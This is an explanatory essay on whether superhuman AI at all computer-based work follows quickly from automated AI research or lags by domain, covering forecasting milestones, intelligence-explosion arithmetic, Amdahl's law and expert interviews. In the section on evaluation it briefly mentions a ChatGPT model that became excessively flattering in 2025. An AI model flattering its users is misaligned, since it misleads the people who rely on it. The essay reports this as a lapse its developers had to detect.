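# Is superhuman AI at all computer-based work one hard problem or a long tail of domains?

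## The two views and the terms they use

AI systems already outperform most people at some kinds of computer-based work and lag well behind them at others. Forecasters who expect AI to overtake the best humans at all such work disagree about how far apart in time the remaining advances will come. On the single-problem view, the hard part is building AI that can do AI research and learn an unfamiliar job over weeks of doing it, and AI will master all other computer-based work soon after. On the long-tail view, many fields need their own data, tests or real-world experience, so AI will become superhuman in them years after it does in AI research.

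Computer-based cognitive work means any task a person can do entirely through a computer, whatever the occupation. It includes programming, tax advice, video editing and negotiation over a video call. It excludes plumbing, surgery and the bench work of a chemistry experiment, but includes designing the experiment and analysing its data. The dispute concerns what AI systems can do, regardless of how long organisations take to adopt them. A system that drafts contracts better than a law firm's partners has that ability even if the firm takes years to buy it.

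### How AI systems acquire skills

Companies train today's AI systems in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text, code or other media in an enormous collection, mostly from the internet, and gains broad knowledge without being trained for a particular job. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the system attempts tasks, a rule scores each attempt, and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scores higher. A training environment is a task packaged with its scoring rule. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives examples from AI research in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 interview. A developer can give the model eight graphics chips, ask it to train a small language model, and score it on how good the small model is. Or a developer can plant a subtle bug in a training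 recipe and reward the model for finding it.

Both examples work because a cheap, reliable check separates success from failure, which makes a task verifiable. Programs have tests, and formal proofs have proof checkers. Essays are harder to check because they need human readers, who disagree and have to be paid. A trade negotiation produces a single outcome, months later, and nobody can fully work out what caused it. Verifiability comes in degrees, though. Greenblatt grants that it may be hard to build an environment that scores essays as human readers would, but still thinks developers can "do a bit of that".

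Transfer means improvement on tasks a model never trained on. If practice at programming makes a model better at contract law, the developer gets that improvement without building anything for contract law. Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It matters most where experience is scarce. A corporate strategist may see the results of only a handful of big decisions in a career, whereas a model can run a program's tests thousands of times overnight. The less a skill transfers from other domains, the more a system depends on learning efficiently from the experience available in the domain itself.

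Training of this sort produces uneven ability, which researchers call jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. People are uneven too, so the group, from Google DeepMind, compares a model with a human population and counts it as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. For each task *i* they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human mean *μ*, divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, and clip the result at a limit *C* (3, for instance) so that one freakish strength does not swamp the rest:

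*z*ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ))

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these *z* values across the tasks. In a worked example with only two tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, so *J* was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and *J* fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method. Because *J* measures only how much a model's scores vary, a model that is equally bad at every task has a *J* of zero.

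In *AI #196* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported a rush of major mathematical proofs by AI and also called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. His view of the writing is one commentator's taste, but this is the sort of profile people mean when they call AI jagged.

### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary for future AI progress comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. A supplement to the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), defines four milestones: the superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The group's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, keeps some of these names, changes the requirements for several of them, and adds the automated coder and the top-expert-dominating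 AI (TED-AI).

| Milestone | Defined by | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Do the coding involved in AI research as well as the company's top coder and 30 times faster. On 5% of its computing budget, the company can run 30 such agents for every human researcher it has. |
| SAR | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers. |
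| SIAR | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Exceed the SAR's skill by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and the SAR, with the same speed and numbers. |
| ASI (April 2025) | Kokotajlo and Lifland | At every cognitive task, beat the best human professional by twice the margin that separates that person from the median professional. |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | Replace an AI project's entire coding staff, on 5% of its computing power, with no loss of pace compared with human coders working without AI. |
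| TED-AI | AI Futures Project | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In practice: with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not all at once. |
| ASI (December 2025) | AI Futures Project | Pass the same 95% test while beating the best human by twice the margin between the best human and the median professional. |

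For the researcher milestone, the AI Futures Project defines how to measure "twice the margin". It imagines drawing an unlimited number of researchers from the process that produced the project's staff, finds the percentile at which the AI would fall among them, and converts that percentile into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the best human researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is 9 above it.

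The two sets of definitions differ notably on the SAR. The April version must work 30 times faster than the best human and in 30 times the numbers. The December version need only match the judgement about experiments of a staff made up entirely of top researchers, and also qualify as an automated coder. Later posts from the same group describe the milestones by what a company would choose. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, place the automated coder at the point where the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place the SAR at the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. They now expect this in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

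The coder and researcher milestones concern one field, but ASI covers all of them, so its date is unusually sensitive to the slowest domains. Let *T*(*d*) be the date on which AI passes the required level in domain *d*. Under the April 2025 definition, the date of ASI is the latest *T*(*d*), so a system that surpasses humans in 999 domains but trails them in one more is not yet an ASI. The 95% threshold softens this, since many small specialisms could fit inside the remaining 5% of jobs. But a job counts only when AI can do all of it, so one missing skill that many jobs require, such as working out what a client really wants, could delay the milestone by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) describes TED-AI as AI that can "do all digital tasks", which omits the 5% allowance even though a long tail might fall within it.

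A system gets three months to prepare, with a technology company's money to spend on data and experts. It can therefore qualify even if it starts out knowing nothing about a trade, provided it learns the trade in that time. Much of the disagreement is about whether three months would be enough in nearly every trade.

### What each view claims

The single-problem view can be stated as a testable prediction. Once AI can do the whole job of AI researchers and can improve at an unfamiliar job from the feedback it gets there, it will surpass the best humans at virtually all other computer-based work within a year or two, without people having to prepare each domain by hand. Greenblatt expects a shorter gap. If he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect an AI that beats all humans on the job "probably within a year". Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that widening superintelligence from AI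 research to every cognitive task takes about half the gain in capability that separates a SAR from a SIAR, because many research skills would carry over. They say such estimates rest heavily on intuition.

This view is appealing partly because of the kind of skill AI seemed to lack. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that when the group began writing, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, meaning the ability to break a large task down, notice mistakes and change approach when stuck. These skills help with long tasks in almost any subject. Long-horizon learning also requires the system to get better at a particular job over weeks, and a system with long-horizon agency could still be poor at this.

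The long-tail claim is that many computer-based domains need their own training tasks, data or real-world feedback, and that the best humans will stay ahead in them for several years after AI takes over AI research. Steve Newman gives a short version of this claim in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He suggests that coding, technical research, business planning and legal analysis may each need a separate way to generate practice data and judge outputs, probably with help from experts in the field. He does not see how any research organisation could quickly improve a system whose outputs nobody can evaluate well, however much of its own work the organisation has automated.

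Either claim could become unfalsifiable if defended carelessly. A defender of the single-problem view can explain any lagging domain by saying that long-horizon learning has not really been solved yet, and a defender of the long-tail view can always find some obscure craft in which a human still leads. A fair test needs a measure of on-the-job learning that does not depend on the lagging domains. It also has to test the long-tail claim as stated, that many domains will lag by years.

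The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated an earlier version of this question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence rests on a fairly small number of deep insights, and that a machine built on them could improve itself and quickly acquire the rest. Hanson thought that the power of minds comes mainly from a large stock of separate facts, methods and small improvements, which many people and firms build up over time and no single discovery can replace. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could arrive as a wide range of services, each built for bounded tasks, rather than as one system that does everything. He also expected AI to automate the development of new services, and a fast enough supply of specialists could cover all computer-based work as quickly as one generalist, so his proposal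 does not by itself favour the long-tail view.

Most present-day forecasters hold a view between these two. Greenblatt expects AI to be far better in some domains than in others, but he also sees some transfer to nearly every cognitive task people do. In a comment on Newman's essay, he wrote that he expects full automation to arrive everywhere at around the same time, "putting aside vision and physical tasks". Physical tasks are outside this dispute, but vision is a large exception because a great deal of computer-based work consists of looking at images, layouts or footage. In the same discussion, Lifland also expected less jagged automation than Newman did. He thinks the key skill is research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments, and that it is fairly general across domains, though he grants that expertise helps.

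Kokotajlo offers a variant of the single-problem view that has one condition instead of two. In the *AI Futures Model* post, he names continual learning and data efficiency as the two limits of current AI that he finds especially plausible. He is not sure that automating AI research requires overcoming either of them, and he expects breakthroughs on such limits to start soon after automation has sped up research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI might master AI research after most other labour, because it takes such a broad set of abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland report this argument and dispute it. If Erdil and Barnett are right, few domains would remain once AI had mastered AI research.

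Greenblatt also has a fallback argument. He thinks an AI that excelled at research and development, including chips and robots, could transform the world even if it remained mediocre at politics. If so, the long-tail view could be true but matter less than its holders suppose.

### One job: the podcast's video editor

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Greenblatt appeared, regularly asks his guests how long it will be before AI can replace his video editors. He finds it easy to get lost in abstractions about jobs he does not understand, but he knows why language models struggle with this one. The job is a good test case because an editor can do all of it on a computer. An editor watches hours of footage, decides what to cut, times the cuts to speech and expression, and learns over many episodes what the host and audience like. A program can check whether sound and picture are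 in sync, but people have to judge whether a conversation feels well paced.

On the single-problem view, AI overtakes the human editor within a year or so of mastering AI research and on-the-job learning, even if nobody at an AI company has thought about podcasts. A general system might join the show as a trainee would, take Patel's corrections for a few weeks and surpass the editor. If that didn't work, automated researchers would find its weakness in video and build the missing training far faster than human staff could.

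The long-tail view predicts that the editor will stay better than AI for years. AI companies have little reason to build training environments for podcast editing, no scoring rule captures good pacing, and each episode yields only a few comments to learn from. Even a brilliant automated researcher would face the same shortage of judgements about what makes editing good.

Greenblatt's answer falls between these. He expects the editor before AI can do every human job, perhaps around the time AI research is fully automated, and adds that the timing is "very sensitive" to how much effort developers put into video understanding. He therefore accepts the long-tail view's claim that developers' attention helps decide when AI masters a domain, but he does not accept a lag of years. Patel began the conversation as a sceptic, expecting a shortage of expert human data to slow progress, and ended it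 saying that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that very fast progress is plausible. He may have moved further, since Mowshowitz lists him among those who revised their forecasts in late 2026.

If AI takes over AI research and learns other unfamiliar jobs well, but the best human editors still make a better episode three years later, the single-problem view is wrong about this job. If a system that nobody trained on editing beats those editors within a few months, the long-tail view is wrong about it. An AI win before AI research is automated would be harder to interpret, because it might come from a company training hard on video, and that would be little evidence about domains where no company trains hard.

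## The argument that automated AI research leads to everything else

People who hold the single-problem view rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from several of them, it has five steps:

1. AI companies will automate AI research before most other computer-based work, because much of it is verifiable and because they are trying hardest there.
2. Automated researchers will then improve AI many times faster than human researchers could.
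3. A system that can carry a long research project through has learned to plan, notice its mistakes and change course, and it can do the same in other fields.
4. Faster research will also produce systems with better data efficiency than people have, and these can quickly pick up whatever knowledge of a trade they still lack.
5. So once companies have automated AI research, superhuman performance at everything else takes little extra time.

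Someone could accept the first two steps and still expect a long tail, since both concern a single field. The third and fourth steps extend the argument to other fields. The speed-up also matters for these steps, because a gap that would take human researchers thirty years to close would close quickly if research ran hundreds of times faster.

### Why AI research might come early

Erdil and Barnett argue that AI research needs so many abilities that AI may master it late. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply with three reasons to expect early automation: companies have a strong incentive to automate their own research first, they can easily get data about it, and the work is cognitive. Coding is also a large part of the job, and it has been among the occupations most exposed to AI so far.

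On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt and Patel both compare machine-learning research with mathematics, where success is easy to check and AI has advanced quickly. Greenblatt thinks machine-learning research is in some ways easier to train AI on. A researcher trying to halve the time a model takes to reach a given accuracy can measure partial progress, whereas a mathematician often can't tell how close an attempted proof is to working. Separate improvements to a model also usually still help when combined. And he considers the field shallow, because a newcomer can quickly grasp one of its most important ideas, the scaling law, which is the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. The deepest ideas in mathematics take longer to understand.

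Training environments for AI research use small models, whereas the real work involves far larger ones, so Greenblatt would add short experiments on a bigger model and a few runs at full scale. He would also train the system on its own past research, since a company often learns afterwards which experiments were useful. He expects the transfer from this training to the real job to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

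Patel doubted that this would produce new ideas. He said AI had found proofs and counterexamples, but nothing comparable to the founding of group theory. He also said it is easier to reward a system for lowering a model's error than for coming up with scaling laws. Greenblatt sees a continuum between solving such problems and having new ideas, with AI still moving up it, and he doubts that AI research depends much on deep insight. For example, he thinks reinforcement learning on written-out chains of thought, the method behind today's reasoning models, could have given interesting results on GPT-3, a 2020 model, if anybody had done it well and at scale. He attributes the delay largely to technical details, such as bugs and badly chosen settings. If he is right, automated researchers mostly need good judgement about fiddly experiments. He thinks current systems already match mediocre human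 researchers, though mediocre researchers contribute little.

He says this training may not cover one part of the job, deciding how to run very large experiments, which a company can run only a few times. In this respect, AI research resembles the kinds of work that supporters of the long-tail view describe. Companies can partly address the problem by using small runs to predict the results of large ones, or by training smaller models more often. If AI still makes these decisions badly after years of such effort, that would be evidence against AI quickly mastering similar decisions in other fields.

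*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, defends the later steps of the argument but is more cautious about this one. Developers have abundant data on coding but much less that demonstrates research taste, and the skills models learn through reinforcement learning still seem to carry over to other tasks only to a limited extent. If that continues, companies may have to build training data for most parts of the research process, perhaps by recording researchers' screens. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

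### How much faster research would then go

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a SAR would make AI software improve 25 times faster than human researchers could alone. They start with researchers who work 30 times faster but have only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. Based on informal polls, they guess that this shortage would leave 22% of the benefit, a speed-up of about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by another 2.5. They then roughly halve the result because copies of one system share blind spots, which gives 26. A second method, based on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, gives 24. A third method, multiplying separate estimates for each way a SAR could save time or computing power, gave 417, which they judged too high.

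The evidence behind these figures is thin, and the forecasters have since lowered some of their estimates. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model, in large part because the group now expects smaller speed-ups before full automation. In the discussion below *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Greenblatt said he thought the multipliers were too high, but that this was partly offset by somewhat overestimating the human work between milestones. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the scenario's.

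He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his own median estimate is four or five years of AI progress in the first year after automation. He likens five years of progress to the distance from GPT-3 to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2026. He estimates that Mythos 5 took over a thousand times as much computing power as GPT-3, and automated researchers would have to make a similar advance without that growth. He thinks a developer using today's methods and GPT-3's computing power would get a model somewhat better than GPT-4, about as good as the best of three years ago. Improvements in algorithms and data therefore account for only part of the progress since GPT-3, and he reckons it would take about eight years' worth of them to match five years of overall progress.

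Whether research could keep up that pace depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, summarize this with *r*, the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. They measure software by how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of hardware, so once AI does all the research, doubling the software doubles the research workforce.

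The condition for runaway progress follows in two steps. For software to double once, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before. But the workforce has meanwhile doubled. If *T*ₙ is the time the *n*th doubling takes, then

*T*ₙ₊₁ / *T*ₙ = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

This ratio is below 1, and progress accelerates without further help, exactly when *r* > 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With *r* = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With *r* = 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, so progress slows, though software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. The model leaves out the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Including it would bring both paths closer to steady exponential growth.

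Eth and Davidson take several estimates of *r* from the research group Epoch AI. The median is 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. These figures measure only efficiency, and leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run, so Eth and Davidson adjust upwards to a best guess of 1 to 4. Most of that range implies acceleration, but all the data come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year.

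Computing power may be the weakest point in the case for a runaway speed-up, because researchers need it to test ideas and some ideas only work at large scale. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments need less compute and training runs take less time, so researchers could do more with the same hardware as software improved. Forethought concedes that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of *r* should be halved, which could "very plausibly block" the speed-up.

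The effect of halving *r* depends on its starting value. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median assumptions imply an *r* of about 4, and they report that Davidson's more recent estimate was 1.2. Halving 4 gives 2, at which each doubling still takes about 29% less time than the last. Halving 1.2 gives 0.6, at which each doubling takes about 59% more. The two sides differ mainly over how to count new capabilities. Davidson estimates how much less computing power new methods need to match an old system, then doubles the result to allow for abilities the old system lacked. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also consider how much more computing power the old methods would need to match a new system, and no amount may be enough. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. This is a fair point about chess and supports a higher *r*, but it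 doesn't support 4 in particular because it gives no figure for AI research.

An *r* below 1 would not by itself rule out Greenblatt's estimate. Eth and Davidson calculate that if *r* were 0.9 and the first doubling took only three days, the first year would bring about 30 doublings, or five years of progress at the current rate. But three days is very fast. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 1, the year would bring 12 doublings, or about two years of progress. His median therefore requires either some acceleration or a workforce that is extremely productive from the first day.

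Forethought expects a lack of human data to slow progress in two further ways. Today's models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs that use them. No such writing will exist for methods that automated researchers invent, so systems that still learn inefficiently may be worse at using their own inventions than they were at using ours. AI can also copy examples from human experts, but once it surpasses them it will have to produce better examples itself. Forethought thinks both problems would lengthen successive steps by similar proportions, so progress could still accelerate. It would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long, and a delay of that size would do little to weaken the single-problem view.

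### Three routes from AI research to other work

If research does speed up this much, the resulting AI could become superhuman at tax advice or negotiation because skill at AI research already includes most of what those jobs require, because automated researchers build the missing skills, or because the AI learns each job while doing it. Writers often switch between these claims without saying so, although evidence against one may not count against the others.

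In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Greenblatt wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match people at most underlying cognitive tasks, including learning reasonably efficiently from examples, and so could probably learn to do almost anything quickly. Lifland's belief that research taste is fairly general supports the same conclusion.

Greenblatt was answering a comment in which Newman asked whether such a system would have to be a superhuman creative writer to improve future models' creative writing. Greenblatt thought it wouldn't, since human AI researchers don't need to be great novelists either. He thought researchers with no great understanding of creative writing could still build a system that excelled at it, using the enormous amount of text on the internet. This answer relies on the second claim, that automated researchers will build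 what is missing.

Forethought also argues that automated researchers would build the AI that does other jobs, and rejects the idea that skill at research already includes every other skill. It accepts that trained neural networks generalise poorly, and calls this a strong argument against expecting the network that did the AI research to take over every other job immediately. Instead, the automated researchers would use their speed to invent a highly data-efficient learning algorithm, which would then learn the other jobs. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, human brains evolved for hunting but can also do string theory.

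These examples support the claim that learning methods can spread across domains, but they are weaker evidence about how much experience the methods will need. AlphaZero learned from huge numbers of games against itself, each with exact rules and a clear result, and corporate law has no equivalent to practise on. Forethought proposes that companies check for this problem as they go by developing a learning method on coding and mathematics, then testing how well it learns quite different digital tasks, such as the video game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and outdated government computer systems. If it did well at all of them with little data, it would be reasonable to expect it to cope with other trades.

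Sceptics question how an AI that learns inefficiently could get this far. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes the usual answer, which is that today's clumsy reinforcement learning only has to produce a superhuman AI researcher, and a million copies of it can then work out how to make learning efficient. He agrees that an AI that learned as well as a human would remove much of the need to gather data job by job, but he takes the current effort to gather that data as a sign that AI still lacks the core of human learning.

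Patel's second objection is that automated researchers would lack expert data in fields such as politics or business. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he argued that AI owes much of its recent progress to an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns expert judgement into training material, and that developers in 2022 would have found it very hard to make a model good at coding without such material. Greenblatt replied that developers have gained more from learning which training environments to build, and from using AI to build them, than from hiring more experts. He put spending on computing power at perhaps ten or twenty times spending on data. Patel answered that oil is also only a small share of the economy, yet everything would stop without it. He is right that spending shares can't settle the question. Greenblatt also suggested a better test, comparing current methods using very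 few human experts with 2024 methods using a great many. He predicts that the current methods would do quite well.

Even if automated researchers can build other skills, they need to know when they have succeeded. Patel doubted that a model designing its successor could tell whether the successor would run a business well, because nobody can turn that job into a quick test. Greenblatt proposed holding back some training environments for testing and watching how the new system handles strange real-world tasks over a few days. He would treat good performance as some evidence about longer tasks, though he said the details would vary. A few days of observation is enough to catch an obviously incompetent manager, but it gives much weaker evidence about decisions whose results take a year to appear.

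The third claim, that AI will learn each job by doing it, starts from the example of people. Notes published by the Dwarkesh Podcast estimate that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, tokens being the word fragments in which developers measure text. Developers train leading language models on trillions. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million and are no less intelligent. People therefore prove that far more efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers will find it soon.

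Greenblatt would train AI in a huge number of settings where it has to adapt quickly to succeed. Such a system could then learn to be an engineer at the chipmaker TSMC without having trained on that company's work. Forethought expects AI to learn partly from recordings of people working. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience of each job. Forethought's main worry is that firms will refuse to share such data, but it still guesses that AI will be able to take over most jobs within a year after the explosion where firms compete. This estimate is for matching the people who do those jobs, which is easier than surpassing the best of them.

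The first of these claims is in tension with the early automation of AI research. If companies can train an automated researcher on small exercises because the field is shallow and easy to score, the researcher may learn little about persuading a hostile client. If the job instead demands almost every human cognitive ability, mastering it would bring most other jobs within reach, but there is less reason to expect AI to master it early. Greenblatt avoids part of this difficulty by expecting a good deal of transfer. He describes current systems as reasonably good at science in general and extremely good where feedback comes fast. Forethought's version avoids more of the difficulty, because even a fairly narrow researcher might invent a learning method with broad uses. It is therefore easier to defend than the claim that research skill already includes the other skills, but it depends heavily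 on a learning method that nobody has yet built.

### How AI 2027 sized the step to everything else

The best-known estimate of how much extra work breadth requires is Kokotajlo and Lifland's, made for AI 2027. They measure the distance between milestones in human-only years, the time people would need to cover it with fixed hardware and no help from AI. They treat past research as a stock that grows from about 10 years' worth when AI matches the company's median researcher to 15 years' worth at the SAR, a factor of 1.5. The gap between SAR and SIAR is by definition twice the gap between the median researcher and SAR, so the stock has to grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, to about 34 years' worth. The jump therefore takes about 19 human-only years.

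They then estimate the distance from the SIAR to ASI as a multiple of that jump. Beating the best person in a whole field by the required margin takes a bit less than one jump, and extending that ability from AI research to every other cognitive task takes about half of one. Together these come to 1.25 jumps, which they raise to a median of 1.5 to allow for changes in *r*, with an 80% range from 0.3 to 7.5. From this, their simulation gives a median of 95 human-only years, with a range from 2.4 years to a million. They think the upper end is probably too high.

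The only reason the AI 2027 supplement gives for the half-jump is that research skills will carry over, especially if developers train the AI in environments meant to teach general skills. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a reader objected that such an important step needed more argument. An AI 2027 author replied that fully mastering work that requires long-horizon agency in many different situations should involve agency skills that transfer fairly well, and that AI with superhuman data efficiency could quickly pick up the knowledge it needs for new tasks. The author agreed that the supplement hadn't justified the step thoroughly and said the team "didn't get around to it".

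Both reasons are plausible, but neither supports an estimate of half a jump rather than a tenth of a jump or two jumps. The second reason also assumes that AI will have superhuman data efficiency by then, but a system could do excellent AI research without it, a possibility the AI Futures Project itself later acknowledged.

The exact size of the jump for breadth matters less than one might expect, because a SIAR would do the research much faster than humans. With the median inputs and 1.25 jumps, Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula gives about 59 human-only years from SIAR to ASI. Without the half-jump for breadth it gives about 28, so breadth adds about 31 years of human research. They estimate that a SIAR speeds up research 250-fold, which would shorten those 31 years to between six and seven weeks. If breadth took two whole jumps, four times their estimate, the full distance to ASI would be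 about 280 human-only years, or little more than one calendar year at the same rate.

So the conclusion depends much more on the 250-fold multiplier than on the half-jump, and the multiplier comes from estimates about AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply the SAR's 25 by about 10, after asking a handful of researchers how much better the best researchers are than the median at choosing and interpreting experiments. Applying the multiplier to every other field assumes that becoming good at sales or diplomacy depends mostly on improving software. They expect synthetic data, training material produced by AI, to ease any shortage of human data. That may work for contracts or spreadsheets, but if an AI has to wait six months to learn whether a sales strategy succeeded, researchers who work 250 times faster will not shorten that wait.

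## Whether AI research is itself one skill or many

To speed up AI research 250-fold, AI has to speed up nearly every part of improving a model. If these parts depend on one skill, or on several that improve together, a system that masters coding and small experiments will soon handle the rest. If they depend on many separate skills, AI research has its own long tail, and the skill that AI is slowest to learn could delay full automation by years.

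### What improving a model involves

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on how far AI could take over AI research, with participants from AI companies, universities and government. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides AI research between two roles. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running, make training more efficient, and build datasets and simulated environments. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results, design tests of what models can do, and decide which projects get computing power.

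Toner and colleagues also arrange the work as a ladder, ordered roughly by how hard each rung looks to automate. Software and hardware engineering is at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of several benchmarks for the bottom rung, a few for the second and none for the top two. Outsiders might therefore see little evidence of progress on the upper rungs until shortly before full automation.

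Data work could lag because it is hard to know beforehand which data will help. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that researchers get ahead by exploring data, building intuitions and starting risky training runs on a hunch. While training the Tülu 3 model, his team found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that steadily optimising a score leads to such discoveries.

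But an employee of a leading AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself. Greenblatt thinks most improvements in pretraining data have come from learning how to filter internet text, which researchers can study through experiments, with very little help from outside experts. Automated researchers could also try many more mixtures of data than Lambert's team did, though each trial would use computing power.

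Evaluation could lag too. Companies already use language models to grade other models' answers on a massive scale, but Lambert thinks models aren't much better than people at judging between responses. He doubts that AI graders would catch a fault like the one in GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that became excessively flattering in 2025. Patel said OpenAI needed feedback from actual use to learn that another model, GPT-4.5, wasn't very good.

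Newman stresses the last candidate, expertise in the fields that developers want a model to learn. Greenblatt replied that, outside machine learning and software, knowledge that a system can't quickly pick up on the job is almost never important for building more capable AI. His main exception is getting data from people, and he doesn't expect developers to need that in the end.

In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland said that AI 2027's progress multiplier measures how much faster AI gets better at AI research, and covers all the work that researchers and engineers at AI companies now do towards that. He would treat data collection separately. A company could therefore have a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and still need doctors or lawyers to supply examples when it trained a model in their fields. A shortage of examples would delay AI's progress in medicine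 or law without lowering the multiplier.

### Experiments that a company can try only a few times

When Patel asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast which part of AI research is least verifiable, Greenblatt chose "making calls on large experiments". A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers can't always replace a big experiment with many small ones. Greenblatt gave GPT-4.5 as an example of a big training run that disappointed its developers, and mentioned rumours of others.

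He thinks companies have responded by making smaller models than they could, so that they can train more of them and learn from each. His evidence is that the price per token of leading models has not risen much since GPT-4, although companies now have far more computing power. He grants that other factors also favour small models, including how reinforcement learning works. If he is right, a company can get more tries by accepting a somewhat weaker model.

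Patel had heard that many failed runs came from subtle bugs that only a handful of people know how to find. Greenblatt repeated a rumour that one veteran researcher improved Google DeepMind's next training run just by reading the code, because he knew where to look. But Greenblatt expects bug-finding to be among the easier skills to train, since developers can reproduce most such bugs on a small model with little compute and check whether the AI finds them. He is less sure about training AI to decide which large preliminary tests to run, or to choose a model's settings when the evidence is unclear. He said AI might struggle most with these decisions, though he currently expects enough transfer from other training for it to make them well.

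The argument about bugs is convincing because a planted bug has a known answer. His expectation about the other decisions has no such support, and companies have not published measurements that would test it. But human experts have also seen only a few runs at the largest scale, which helps his case. To match them, an AI would need to learn roughly as much from each run as they do, or make up the difference by studying a company's records of past experiments.

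### Amdahl's law

Newman's objection comes from a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. Let *p* be the share of the work that gets faster and *s* the factor by which it gets faster. The speed-up of the whole, *S*, is then

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI makes 95% of AI research 30 times faster and people do the remaining 5% at their usual pace. The whole then goes about 12 times faster. If AI did the 95% instantly, *p*/*s* would fall to zero and *S* would reach 1/0.05 = 20. No further improvement in that 95% could raise it. The same formula gives the largest share of the work that could stay at human speed under each of AI 2027's multipliers:

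| Milestone | Estimated speed-up of AI research | Largest share that can stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% |
| SAR | 25 | 4% |
| SIAR | 250 | 0.4% |
| ASI | 2,000 | 0.05% |

In a 40-hour week, 0.4% is less than ten minutes. Reaching even these limits would require the rest of the work to take no time. Newman points out that the law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast. He describes a 2,000-fold speed-up as "pricing to perfection". In the discussion he imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI were superhuman at 190 of them but gave no help with the other ten, those ten would be at least 1% of the work, and progress could speed up at most 100-fold.

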